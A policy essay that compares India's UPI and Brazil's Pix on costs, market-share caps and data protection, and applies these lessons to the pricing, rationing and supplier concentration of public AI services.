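| The operator recovers its costs from | Member institutions | Member institutions | Member institutions |
| Companies earn | Subsidies and income from other products | Fees and income from other products | Fees and income from other products |

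India's rate is higher because it would apply to far fewer payments. One advantage of Brazil's arrangement is that each institution sets its own fee, so a shop can move to a cheaper one, and several digital banks charge businesses nothing. India's framework fixes a standard rate and the share each company receives. Brazil's other advantage is that it never had to announce that a free service would start to cost money.

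Even so, Brazilians are quick to suspect that it might. In January 2025 the tax authority extended its rules on reporting transactions, including Pix payments, to digital banks and payment companies. A false rumour spread widely that this was a tax on Pix, and the government withdrew the change in response. A government that plans to charge for a service later would do better to charge a few large users a small fee from the start.

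### A million requests beside a million payments

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose a farm advice service sends a model 1,000 tokens per request, including its instructions, and gets 500 back. A million requests then use 1 billion tokens of input and 500 million of output.

In August 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, its main model at the time. A million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would have cost $6,250 with GPT-5 and $250 with GPT-5 nano, the smallest version. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens the user never sees, and 2,000 of those per request would have raised the GPT-5 bill to $26,250.

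| One million of | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pix payments, BCB's charge only | $180 |
| UPI payments to merchants, all companies' costs (RBI estimate, 2022) | $23,000 |
| Short answers from GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | $250 |
| Short answers from GPT-5, August 2025 | $6,250 |
| The same answers with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each | $26,250 |

Once the banks' and apps' costs are included, a payment can cost more than a short answer from a good model. People who say that payments are nearly free and AI is expensive are usually thinking of the first row, which leaves those costs out. The AI figures also omit costs, such as the app, support staff and checking answers. OpenAI's prices may, however, include a profit that a public operator wouldn't need.

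The larger difference is who bears the cost. A central bank can offer a free payment service cheaply because banks do most of the work, which they accept because they want the customer's account. A public translation service brings in no deposits, so whoever runs the model has to pay for each answer or find someone else who will.

The work behind an AI request also varies much more than the work behind a payment. The messages for a ₹50,000 payment are no longer than those for a ₹50 one. But an AI agent working through a long legal file might read 2 million tokens and write 100,000, which would cost $3.50 at the GPT-5 prices, the same as 560 of the farmer's questions. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A service meant to help speakers of India's smaller languages may therefore cost the most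 to run when they use it.

If Indians made as many AI requests as UPI payments, about 24 billion a month, the yearly bill at those prices would be about ₹6 billion with GPT-5 nano and ₹157 billion with GPT-5. The second figure is one and a half times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Whether free provision is affordable therefore depends on the choice of model, and a small model may be good enough for tasks such as translating a bus timetable.

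These prices are already old, and the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. The total bill may not fall, because users move to better models and give them longer tasks.

### The cost of replacing the model

A government that trains its own model also has to replace it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, worth $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The 9.3 million GPU hours that India had granted to 237 projects by August 2026 would cover about three such runs.

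Staying at the frontier costs far more. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, a fixed annual budget that covered a whole frontier run in the first year would cover only about a fourteenth of one three years later. A government can get more for its money by copying published methods or adapting other developers' open-weight models, as long as those developers keep publishing them.

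The replacement cost matters most when few people use the model. If replacement costs R a year, each answer costs c to produce and users make N requests a year, the average cost of an answer is c + R/N. If R is $10 million and c is an eighth of a cent, an answer costs about 10 cents at 100 million requests a year, nearly all of it for replacement, and less than a quarter of a cent at 10 billion.

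A national model that few people use is expensive no matter how efficiently it runs. A shared service such as Bhashini can avoid much of this cost by switching to whichever model is best.

### Ways to ration

When a public AI service is free or cheap, people may ask for more than it can supply. Suppose a computing pool has 10,000 GPU hours to give out this month. A start-up requests 8,000 hours to train a speech model and 100 students request 50 hours each, for a total of 13,000.

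At India's subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, the start-up would pay ₹520,000 and each student ₹3,250. If all of them are willing to pay, the operator still has to decide who goes without. It could raise the price until demand falls by 3,000 hours, but the students would probably be priced out before the start-up.

Under a quota of 5,000 hours per applicant, every student gets a place and the start-up gets the other 5,000 hours. Those hours may be useless to the start-up if its model needs 8,000.

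In a **queue**, if the start-up applied first, it gets its 8,000 hours, 40 students get theirs, and the other 60 wait until next month. Many research computing centres soften this by moving recent heavy users further back.

The operator could charge a usage fee, giving everyone 50 free hours and charging the unsubsidised price after that. India's subsidy covers up to 40 per cent of the cost, so the unsubsidised price would be at most about ₹108 an hour. The start-up would owe up to ₹860,000 for its 8,000 hours. It might pay, request fewer hours or buy from a private supplier. Any fee it paid would help to buy more GPUs.

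Programmes mix these methods. India subsidises approved users of its pool and makes much larger grants to a few developers. In 2025 it promised Sarvam AI 4,096 advanced GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. This is almost twice what the 237 projects received in total.

The European Union's AI Factories, a network of public supercomputing centres, give start-ups and small companies free computing time at three levels. Under the terms published in 2025, beginners could get up to 5,000 GPU hours and more experienced users up to 50,000. Both groups would get an answer in a few working days, while larger requests went through a fuller review. ACCESS, which allocates time on American research computers, similarly requires only a short project description for the lowest level of credits but a full proposal for the highest.

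These ladders make sense because the effort of applying grows with the amount requested. They would suit India's pool particularly well, since its immediate problem is too few users, and a long review of a student's request for 50 hours saves nothing when GPUs are idle.

Training jobs can wait in a queue and run overnight, but a farmer waiting for an answer can't. A shared AI service needs free allowances and fees instead. India's new UPI fee is a reasonable model because it leaves 96 per cent of merchant payments free and charges only the largest. This approach suits AI better than payments, since larger AI requests cost more to serve. Some users would open several accounts to get more free allowances, much as a shop might split a bill to avoid the fee, so limits should apply to organisations as well as accounts.

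India's subsidy scheme also held back part of the money until a bank met its reliability targets, which is worth copying. For AI, uptime alone would be a poor target. When a payment system runs short of money, it starts to fail and everyone notices, but an AI operator that hasn't received its subsidy for six quarters can keep the service up with a smaller model or shorter answers while the advice gets worse. The subsidy should therefore also depend on regular tests of the answers, run by someone other than the operator.

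## How far a few companies can dominate a public system

More than 100 third-party apps can start a UPI payment, but two of them, PhonePe and Google Pay, started 77 per cent of all UPI payments in October 2026. NPCI has had a rule against such dominance since 2020 but has never enforced it. Pix has no such rule, yet its payments are spread much more evenly.

### The rail, the apps and the suppliers

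Both countries deliberately concentrate payments on a single rail. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports that UPI carried 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026. Pix carried 54.7 per cent of Brazil's in the second half of 2025, according to Monitor do Mercado. A single rail lets any customer pay any shop. India's plan to license rivals to NPCI was never carried out. Marinho (2026) argues in *O Pix e a Concorrência no Sistema Financeiro Nacional* that the main danger of a dominant public rail is a monopoly of governance rather than high prices. Whoever runs the rail decides which features come next, how quickly, and on what terms others can use them. A limit on market share can't prevent this, because the rail is supposed to have all the users.

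UPI does not need a dominant app to work. If ten companies' apps each started a tenth of UPI payments, every customer could still pay every shop. India's cap applies only to apps.

The suppliers that payment companies rely on get less attention until one of them fails, as when Yes Bank's collapse cut off PhonePe's users in 2020. In Brazil, many institutions connect to Pix through technology companies. Marinho describes how hackers stole about R$670 million from financial institutions in 2025 through one of these companies, Sinqia. The BCB disconnected Sinqia, which also cut off the institutions that relied on it. It then tightened its security rules, which Marinho thinks could push out small firms that can't afford to comply. Protecting a system against risks from its suppliers can therefore increase concentration among the firms that use them.

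Phone companies are suppliers too. Tap-to-pay Pix works only on Android phones and in only one of the main digital wallets. Banco Central do Brasil attributes these limits to private companies' decisions.

### India's cap and its deadlines

In November 2020 NPCI announced that no third-party app could start more than 30 per cent of UPI payments, measured over three months. PhonePe and Google Pay were already far above that limit. NPCI gave them until the end of 2022, then extended the deadline by two years, and in December 2024 by another two.

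| | October 2020 | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | about 41% | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | about 41% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All other apps | about 18% | 14.9% | 23.0% |
| UPI payments in the month | 2.1 billion | 16.6 billion | 25.5 billion |

The current deadline for NPCI's cap on UPI market share is 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported on 30 November that NPCI would probably defer the cap a third time, for a shorter period than before, but had not yet decided. A person familiar with the matter said the decision would have been easier if the new merchant fee had started, because the income would help small apps compete. Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections* (2026) reported on 4 December that the fee may not start until after five state elections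 due before March. If both reports are right, NPCI is unlikely to enforce the cap before spring.

Small apps have gained share without enforcement of the 30 per cent limit on any one app. Their combined volume rose from about 2.5 billion payments in October 2024 to 5.9 billion two years later. Most of the share they gained came from Google Pay, which is now close to the limit. PhonePe has lost only 2.6 percentage points in two years, and at that rate would need more than eleven years to reach 30 per cent.

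### What stopping new sign-ups would do

NPCI can't simply cancel payments once an app reaches its limit for the month, because customers would be stranded at the till. NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) sets out a gentler method:

- An app gets a first warning when its share reaches 25 per cent.
- Above 27 per cent, it must show NPCI what it is doing to stay under the limit.
- Above 30 per cent, it must stop signing up new customers.
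- NPCI may grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the app can accept up to half of its usual sign-ups.

Existing customers can keep making payments, even after they change phones. New customers whom PhonePe turns away see a message explaining the rule and can join another app.

NPCI counts each payment towards the payer's app. If a customer uses Google Pay to scan a PhonePe code in a shop, the payment counts for Google Pay. The cap therefore doesn't limit how many shops PhonePe can sign up, however large its share. The cap is also based on the number of payments, not their value, so a ₹10 cup of tea counts as much as a ₹100,000 refrigerator.

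Stopping sign-ups reduces an app's share only if the rest of UPI grows faster than the app does. Of every 100 UPI payments in October 2026, PhonePe started about 45. If its volume stayed at 45, the total would have to rise to 150 before PhonePe's share fell to 30 per cent:

45.1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 150

UPI would therefore have to grow by about 50 per cent, with all the other apps together going from 55 payments to 105. IANS reported that UPI's volume grew 23 per cent year on year in October and 21 per cent in November. At that pace, PhonePe would need about two years. For Google Pay, UPI would have to grow by only 6 per cent, which would take about four months.

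Two years is optimistic, because PhonePe's existing customers would probably pay more often every year even if it stopped signing up new ones. If their payments grew by 10 per cent a year and total UPI payments by 22 per cent, PhonePe would take about four years to comply.

The people who have yet to join UPI may also make few payments at first. PhonePe recently launched a service for basic phones, and Free Press Journal's *'Lowest In World'* reports that the service handles about 300,000 payments a month. PhonePe as a whole started about 11.5 billion payments in October. Moving every basic-phone customer to a rival would not visibly change PhonePe's share.

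The cap would have worked faster if NPCI had enforced it at the first deadline. UPI grew by almost 60 per cent in 2023, which would have reduced an app's share from 46 per cent to below 30 per cent in about a year if its volume had been frozen. Each deferral has made the cap slower to work, because UPI's growth has slowed while PhonePe's share has barely changed.

India has some experience with freezing an app's sign-ups. In January 2024 the RBI imposed severe restrictions on Paytm's bank, and Paytm could not sign up new UPI users again until that October. Its share fell from about 13 per cent to about 7 per cent, much faster than the arithmetic above would predict, but many of its existing customers left because they were worried about their money. PhonePe's customers would have no such reason to leave.

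### A system can obey the cap and stay concentrated

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Sarkisyan used it for Brazilian bank deposits. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The Banco Central do Brasil treats anything above 1,800 as high concentration.

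Four apps with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent would all be within India's cap. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of their squared shares, would be 900 + 900 + 900 + 100 = 2,800.

| Shares of UPI payments | HHI |
|---|---|
| October 2024, PhonePe and Google Pay alone | 3,674 |
| October 2026, PhonePe and Google Pay alone | 3,052 |
| 30, 30, 30 and 10 | 2,800 |
| 30, 30 and twenty apps with 2 each | 1,880 |
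| 40, 40 and 20 | 3,600 |

Full compliance might therefore bring the index only slightly below today's level. Even if PhonePe and Google Pay fell to 30 per cent each and twenty small apps shared the rest equally, UPI would still count as highly concentrated by the Brazilian standard.

The last row is included because some people in the industry have discussed raising the cap. A 40 per cent limit would allow more concentration than UPI has now, and PhonePe would still exceed it by five percentage points. Business Standard's source doubts that PhonePe would willingly give up even those five points.

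NPCI's procedure leaves another gap in the cap because it combines all of an app's UPI handles but doesn't combine apps with the same owner. Walmart controls both PhonePe and Flipkart, the online retailer behind the smaller app Super.money. If PhonePe's share fell to 30 per cent because new customers joined Super.money instead, both apps could obey the rule while Walmart's total share stayed the same.

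### Is the cap worth enforcing?

One argument for the cap is that if a very large app failed, it would disrupt the whole country. PhonePe starts about 370 million payments a day. Rahul Chari, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told Business Standard that systemic risk was "a solved engineering problem", because UPI is interoperable and users can switch apps.

This is partly right, because a PhonePe customer's money is in a bank and another app can reach it. But someone at a till would first have to install that app and register their phone. If all of PhonePe's users switched at once, the other apps would have to handle 82 per cent more payments than usual, with most of the extra payments probably going through Google Pay. If PhonePe's share were 30 per cent, the increase would be 43 per cent. The cap would make an emergency easier to manage, but rivals would still need a lot of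 spare capacity. NPCI could test whether they have it, whatever it decides about market shares.

The market-power argument is harder to assess. PhonePe can't charge customers much for a payment that Google Pay offers free. It began charging a rupee or two for some phone top-ups in 2021, and its share of UPI kept rising, but this is weak evidence of power over payments in general. PhonePe's size probably gives it more influence over NPCI than over its customers. An operator will hesitate to punish a company that starts nearly half of its payments. NPCI's two deferrals fit that explanation, although it may also have worried about slowing UPI's growth.

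Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, denies that the company's size keeps competitors out. He says UPI has 450 million users and could gain 600 million more, and that there is no barrier to entry. According to Free Press Journal, he adds that NPCI set the cap when WhatsApp was about to enter and the market was very different, and that more than 100 third-party apps now operate. He says PhonePe opposes any order to stop signing up new users but would obey it.

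The growth of the small apps supports Nigam's argument. The number of apps is weak evidence, because two apps can do most of the business even when a hundred exist. Nigam also says that PhonePe has invested $1.7–1.8 billion in its UPI business over the past decade. The fact that a company had to spend that much on a free service is poor evidence that rivals face no barrier, even if the barrier is marketing rather than regulation.

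A freeze would also inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. A woman who wants PhonePe because her daughter can show her how to use it would have to learn another app. The inconvenience is fairly small, since every app makes the same payment, and it may be justified to make UPI more resilient. But the case for the cap is weaker now than it was in 2020, when a freeze would have worked quickly.

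### Would the merchant fee help small apps?

If fee-paying purchases are split among apps in the same proportions as other payments, PhonePe and Google Pay would get ₹77 of every ₹100 that apps earn from the postponed fee. Reuters reported a brokerage estimate in which most of the apps' income would also go to the top two.

Apps would share a fifth of the forecast ₹150–180 billion a year, or roughly ₹30–36 billion. PhonePe would get about $140–170 million, close to its average annual investment. An app with 1 per cent of payments would earn $3–4 million. That could keep a small company in business or persuade an investor to support it, but it wouldn't pay for a cashback campaign on PhonePe's scale. PhonePe would also earn more, so the fee is more likely to help small apps survive than catch up.

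The government could divide the money differently. *UPI-MDR* (Singh, 2026) proposes linking each app's revenue to its market share, to support smaller and Indian apps. On a ₹5,000 purchase, every app would now get ₹4. If PhonePe and Google Pay each got ₹3 on the 77 of every 100 such payments they handle, the ₹77 saved would be enough to give the other apps about ₹7.35 on each of the remaining 23. Shops would pay no more, and no customer would be turned away. The amount an app receives per purchase would have to fall gradually as the app grew, or the app would lose money by crossing a threshold.

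The opposition politician Randeep Surjewala argues that the government should have charged dominant foreign companies $50–100 million a year to take part in UPI, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026). This would raise money, but it wouldn't reduce any company's share unless the government gave the proceeds to smaller apps. Charging only foreign companies would also give the US government a much stronger complaint than it has against Pix, since the parent companies of PhonePe and Google Pay are both American. A charge on every app above a certain size would apply to the same two companies without targeting them by nationality.

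### The dispute over one-click checkout

While NPCI was considering how to limit the largest apps, it was working on a feature that might entrench them. *Paytm and Meta-Backed CRED Push Back Against One-Click UPI Checkout Plan* (Prior, 2026) describes a proposal called UPI Meta or UPI Checkout, which would let an online shop save a customer's UPI address or bank account, much as shops already do with card details. The customer would then go straight to the PIN or fingerprint instead of choosing an app each time.

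Paytm, CRED and Super.money were among the companies that objected in a letter to NPCI on 23 July 2026. They expected customers to stay with the app chosen during the first setup. A small app that offers ₹20 cashback now has 52 chances a year to win a payment from someone who orders groceries online once a week, but it may have only one if the customer's choice of app is saved.

The companies have an obvious interest in this, and customers would benefit from a faster checkout, but the companies' reasoning is sound. Letting customers save their choice of app might not raise the leaders' share immediately, since people would save the apps they already use. But it would preserve the existing division of the market just as small apps have begun to change it.

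NPCI could keep the convenience of a saved app while reducing the harm. A shop could show the alternatives beside the saved app, or ask the customer to confirm the choice twice a year. A single screen could also let customers change their saved app at every shop, much as Brazilians can move a Pix key to another bank. NPCI should settle these details before shops adopt the feature, because afterwards it would have to persuade millions of people to reconsider a choice they had forgotten.

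### Why Pix payments are less concentrated

Banks' share of Pix payments sent between institutions fell from 63.5 per cent in June 2021 to 44.7 per cent in December 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual do SPI*. The share sent by payment institutions, which include the main account business of the digital bank Nubank, rose from 32.7 to 50.2 per cent. Traditional banks still handle most of the money because they make more of the large payments.

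The BCB puts the HHI for Pix below 1,000, and at 530 for the institutions that receive payments. An index just under 1,000 still allows one firm to have a share of about 31 per cent if the others are tiny. Nubank (2022) reported a billion incoming and outgoing Pix payments a month, when Pix averaged two billion payments a month in total. Each payment is both sent and received, so Nubank handled about a quarter of the four billion sent and received payments.

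A likely explanation for the difference from India is that people use Pix through the institution that holds their account. A Brazilian with an account at Itaú normally pays with Itaú's app, so an app's share of users can't grow much beyond its owner's share of accounts. In India, PhonePe can serve customers of every bank.

Comparing UPI and Pix by the bank that holds the account supports this explanation. In May 2025, State Bank of India customers made about 28 per cent of UPI payments, HDFC Bank customers made about 8 per cent, and customers of hundreds of other banks made the rest. A concentration index based on the payer's bank would probably be a little over 1,000, close to the figure for Pix. Most of UPI's extra concentration appears only when payments are grouped by app.

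Brazil's payment initiators are another test of concentration because, as with Indian payment apps, the company that provides the app need not hold the user's account. Banco Central do Brasil attributes their rapid growth in 2025 to one large, established company that began to offer Pix through its digital wallet. This small part of Pix therefore seems to have been concentrated early on.

Other causes probably contributed. Large Brazilian banks had to offer Pix and display it prominently, so customers had less reason to look for another app. Brazil already had popular digital banks, while many Indian banks had poor apps when UPI began. In India, PhonePe and Google Pay also spent heavily to attract customers, while the BCB kept WhatsApp out until Pix was established.

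Account-based access didn't immediately spread payments across more companies either. A Banco Central do Brasil presentation from Pix's first anniversary shows that banks handled 61.4 per cent of Pix payments, slightly less than their 68.1 per cent share of debit and prepaid card payments. Marinho concludes that lower barriers weren't enough to displace the large banks at first. The later shift depended on Nubank and others winning customers' accounts, partly by offering free accounts and credit cards. A country where two banks hold all the accounts couldn't expect the same result from copying Pix.

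Brazil's arrangement makes it harder for new apps to enter the market. An app must either become a regulated institution and persuade people to open an account, or work through the little-used initiation system. India made it much easier for technology companies to reach everyone's account, and ended up with fewer important apps, though they are better known than Brazil's.

### Who gets the public computing time

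Sarvam AI accounts for about two-thirds of the combined GPU hours that India promised it and granted to the 237 listed projects. That is more than twice the limit India sets on a single payment app's share of UPI transactions.

Yet dividing computing time equally could waste public money by producing many weak models instead of one good one. If the IndiaAI Mission had divided Sarvam's 18 million GPU hours among the 20 model proposals it has chosen, each would have got 900,000, about a third of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3.

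The greater danger is that the same company wins every time. A large grant of computing hours lets a developer build a better model and hire better engineers, which will make its next application look stronger. To prevent this, the pool's operator should publish the hours that each recipient and its owner receive, hold a new competition for each large grant, and reserve some hours for first-time applicants. If the winner also has to publish its model's weights, other developers get some benefit from the winner's hours.

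### When one application dominates a public model

A farm-advice app that sends 70 per cent of the requests to a public model may have that share because it is the best app. Stopping it from signing up new users would do more harm than stopping PhonePe from doing so, because farmers might get worse advice from another app, whereas people can make the same payment without PhonePe.

Another reason for the public operator to worry about such an app is that it can crowd out others. If the model can answer 1,000 requests a second and the farm app sends 900 of them at breakfast time, a clinic's translation tool may become too slow to use. The operator can guarantee each application a minimum share of capacity, let busy applications use idle capacity, and charge them for what they use beyond their share. It should measure shares by computing used, since processing a few long documents can take more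 computing than answering thousands of short questions.

The farm app could also switch to a commercial model or train its own, whereas PhonePe needs UPI to reach every bank and shop. If the app left, the public model would lose 70 per cent of its requests, and the yearly cost of replacing the model would more than triple per answer. That gives the company behind the app enough influence that it could demand lower prices or changes that suit its own users. The operator would be safer if it had several large customers before it committed money to a successor model.

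A gateway would also face concentration among model suppliers. Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey put Anthropic at 32 per cent of business spending on models, OpenAI at 25 and Google at 20. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,049. But OpenAI's share had halved in two years, so the market was unstable as well as concentrated. A cap written to restrain OpenAI in 2023 would soon have applied to a different company. A government should therefore worry less about which supplier is largest than about whether buyers can still switch suppliers.

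### Chips and cloud services

A limit on users wouldn't affect the most concentrated part of AI, which is the supply of chips and cloud infrastructure. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, and it relies on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make its most advanced ones. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together had more than 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025.

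India's pool buys computing from several private data-centre companies, but not in equal amounts. In the first round, in January 2025, Yotta offered nearly half of the 18,693 GPUs. Nvidia made about three-quarters of the chips. If a government bought equal amounts of computing from six data centres that all used only Nvidia chips, the index would be 1,667 for data centres and 10,000 for chips.

This dependence is political as well as commercial. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India and Brazil, could buy. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Neither India nor Brazil has the authority over US export rules or Nvidia's delivery times that NPCI has over PhonePe, which it can order to stop signing up customers.

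As a buyer, though, a government has some power that it lacks as a regulator. It can refuse to buy more than half of its GPU hours from one data-centre company and require each supplier to let users move their data and software elsewhere. It can also buy some chips from AMD or another maker and pay for the work of making popular models run on them. But much AI software works best on Nvidia chips, and a developer may need weeks to adapt it. A small second supply that developers regularly use would help more in an emergency than a larger one that nobody has tested.

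### Setting a limit before anyone exceeds it

India also limited WhatsApp's payment service to 20 million users before its full launch, and NPCI enforced this limit. NPCI later raised it to 40 million and then 100 million, and removed it on 31 December 2024. On the same day, it gave PhonePe and Google Pay two more years to comply with the market-share cap.

WhatsApp's limit was easy to enforce because it took nothing away from existing customers. PhonePe and Google Pay already had hundreds of millions of users between them by the time the general cap of 30 per cent could take effect. As a result, NPCI restrained a newcomer with less than 1 per cent of payments while the two companies that exceeded the cap kept growing.

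This doesn't mean NPCI should have imposed a 30 per cent cap in 2016. With fewer than four apps, at least one must exceed 30 per cent, and a new system will often have one early leader. PhonePe and Google Pay might also have spent less promoting UPI if they had known they couldn't keep all the customers they won.

A better rule would have been public from the start but applied only after UPI reached a certain size, for example a billion payments a month and ten working apps. Companies would have known the limit when they decided how much to invest. The rule should also have covered apps with a common owner and begun with mild measures, such as lower fee income and easier switching, before any freeze on sign-ups. Requiring NPCI to get the RBI's approval and publish its reasons could have made the rule harder to defer.

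Governments can still set limits early for AI, since few public models or gateways have many users yet. The first purchasing contract should limit any one supplier's share, and the first grant should set conditions on model weights and repeat grants. Once a ministry has 300 applications that run only on one company's chips, a clause limiting that company to half of new purchases will be hard to enforce, as India's cap on the market share of UPI apps has been.

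## Who sees the data and what they may do with it

PhonePe and Google Pay spent heavily to win customers for a service that brought in little money. Part of the return was data on how those customers spend, which helps a company decide who might want a loan or an insurance policy.

A ₹200 payment to a grocer leaves a record, and organisations can do four things with it. NPCI reads it to route the payment. The customer's bank keeps it for at least five years, as India's anti-money-laundering law requires. A lender may reuse it months later to judge whether the customer could repay a loan. The RBI publishes statistics in which that payment is one of billions. Most people would accept the routing and the statistics without much thought. The disputes in India and Brazil have mostly been about keeping and reusing the records.

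| Who | UPI | Pix |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | NPCI sees the accounts, amount and time | The BCB sees the same for payments it settles, and holds the key directory |
| Customer's bank | Balance and full account history | Balance and full account history |
| App that isn't the bank's own | The payments its users start | The payments its users start |
| Tax authority | Large transactions that banks report; more on demand | Monthly totals above a threshold; more once it opens a case |
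| Police | Records, usually on a written order | Account records, with a judge's order |

The BCB settles nearly nine in ten Pix payments, so it handles individual records of those payments. NPCI reads the messages it routes and can also call for participants' data and records. Both operators know that a customer paid a grocer, but not what the customer bought.

*Ten Years of UPI*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that payments can reveal facts that nobody recorded. Regular gifts to a temple suggest a religion, and payments to a clinic suggest an illness. This is true of card payments too, but UPI also records the small purchases that people used to make in cash.

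### India's rules on storage and use

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), first regulated where companies keep payment data. Its *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), an order issued on 6 April, gave them six months to store all of it only in India. The RBI said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by payment companies and their suppliers.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) later answered questions about the order under the same title. A company may process a payment abroad but must delete the data there within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. In 2021 the RBI enforced the order by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers. Mastercard could not start again for eleven months.

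CSIS argues that the storage rule gives India fewer opportunities to work with foreign companies, including AI companies, to fight fraud. This is only partly right, because the 24-hour allowance means a foreign fraud model could check a payment as it happens, though its owner couldn't keep the record to study later.

The storage rule also doesn't stop a company in Mumbai from using payment data to sell loans. That is a matter for NPCI, whose *Guideline on usage of UPI API's* (2020) lets members use UPI's software connections to carry out a customer's request, to manage risk and fraud, or for any other purpose NPCI specifies. Only the customer's bank may store the account balance, and other companies may not keep it even in encrypted form.

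NPCI issued this guideline on 25 September 2020, around the time of a dispute about Google Pay in the Delhi High Court. A petitioner had accused the app of breaking the RBI's rules on storing and sharing data. NDTV reported that Google told the court that apps may share customers' transaction data with third parties and group companies if NPCI and the sponsor bank agree. After newspapers reported this, NDTV quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company did not share such data with any third party outside the payments flow. This denial is compatible with what Google told the court about the rules, but it doesn't make clear whether another company in Google's group would count as a third party. In August 2023 the court dismissed petitions against Google Pay, holding that a third-party app doesn't need its own authorisation from the RBI.

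Binoy Viswam, a member of parliament, took a similar complaint to the Supreme Court in 2020, seeking to stop Google, Amazon and WhatsApp from sharing UPI data with their parent companies. The RBI replied that it had issued no instructions on data sharing by UPI apps, and that privacy was a matter for the government. India had no general data-protection law at the time. In practice, NPCI was responsible for limiting what the largest apps did with the data.

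NPCI's group has a stricter rule for India's bill-payment system. Bharat Connect's *Reiteration of Guidelines on Usage of BBPS Customer Data* forbids any use of customers' data for marketing or cross-selling, whereas the 2020 guideline for UPI doesn't mention marketing. A likely reason is that a ban would have removed much of the apps' motive for offering a free service. If India's postponed merchant fee ever starts, NPCI will have less reason to be lenient.

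On some narrower points NPCI has protected users well. ZEE5's *NPCI says user consent must for UPIs capturing location data* (2022) reports that apps need consent to record a user's location and must keep working if the user withdraws it. Consent would mean little if users lost the service by refusing. In June 2026 NPCI told apps and banks to hide UPI addresses, account numbers and all but the last four digits of phone numbers, according to Business Today's *Your UPI payments could soon be more private* (2026). Users had complained that strangers could contact them after a payment. Masking solves that problem, but the app still has the full number.

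India now has a general law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which requires companies to state why they collect personal data and to erase it once they have fulfilled that purpose. But the law's main duties and penalties start only on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). The Data Protection Board, which is supposed to enforce the law, still had no named members in mid-November 2026.

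StartupTalky's *Fintechs, NPCI Seek Exemption from DPDP Consent Clause Over Digital Payments*, citing *The Economic Times*, reports that NPCI and several payment firms asked the government to exempt them from the data protection law's requirement to get consent for every transaction. They have a point. Someone who types a PIN to pay a grocer has already shown that they want to make the payment, and people would soon tap through an extra consent screen without reading it. An exemption would be reasonable if it covered only the payment. CSIS is more worried about the state, because the law gives the central government and its agencies broad exemptions.

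### Brazil's key directory and its leaks

Brazil already had stronger laws when Pix began. A 2001 bank secrecy law covers customers' transactions and binds both the banks and the BCB. Anyone who breaks it can go to prison for up to four years. Police generally need a judge's order to see a customer's transactions. The general data-protection law took effect in September 2020, two months before Pix opened.

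The key directory created a new kind of risk because it could have become a national reverse phone book. For each key, it stores the holder's name, tax number, institution, branch and account number, along with security information such as fraud flags. The Central Bank of Brazil's rules require the customer's consent before an institution registers a key, and allow lookups only to start a Pix payment. The payer sees the payee's name, institution and tax number, though apps hide part of the tax number if the payee is an individual. The payer's institution receives everything linked to the key.

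The rules treat fraud information differently. Institutions may use it in processes not directly related to Pix, but may not let customers search it. A shared warning is more useful if a bank can check it before opening an account, but this wider use also means that a mistaken flag can cause someone trouble well beyond Pix.

The directory has leaked repeatedly. These are some of the larger cases:

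| When | Through whom | Keys exposed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Banese, a bank owned by the state of Sergipe | 395,009 |
| December 2021 | Acesso, a payment company | 160,147 |
| July–September 2022 | Abastece Aí, a payment app | 137,285 |
| July 2025 | Sisbajud, the courts' system for finding and freezing accounts | 46.9 million |

In the first case, someone got into the accounts of two Banese customers, probably by tricking them, and used the bank's connection to look up one phone number after another. Each successful lookup returned a person's details, usually those of someone with no connection to Banese. The leaks didn't expose passwords, balances or payments, so nobody could take money with the stolen data alone, but a caller who knew someone's bank and account number could use them to impersonate the bank convincingly.

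The BCB announced these leaks publicly, including ones small enough that the law didn't require it to. It also limits lookups by giving each user an allowance that refills slowly. Searching for a key that doesn't exist uses more of the allowance, and completing a payment restores some. Later amendments to the Pix rules require institutions to protect their own connections at least as well, and to look for customers who make many searches without paying anyone.

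These measures are sensible, but they couldn't prevent the 2025 leak, which affected about 11 million people and was more than 100 times the size of the first. The data leaked through Sisbajud, a system the state built to help judges find debtors' accounts quickly. It could therefore search far more widely than a customer making a Pix payment. The National Council of Justice, which runs Sisbajud, said it had fixed the fault and informed the police and the data-protection agency. The agency can fine a private company up to R$50 million for a violation but can't fine a public body.

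The Central Bank of Brazil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025) states that nobody has ever successfully attacked the BCB's own systems. This is consistent with the leaks, since the intruders used other organisations' legitimate access. The security of the BCB's own systems did not protect the people whose details were copied, because when hundreds of institutions can query a central database, its security depends on the weakest of them.

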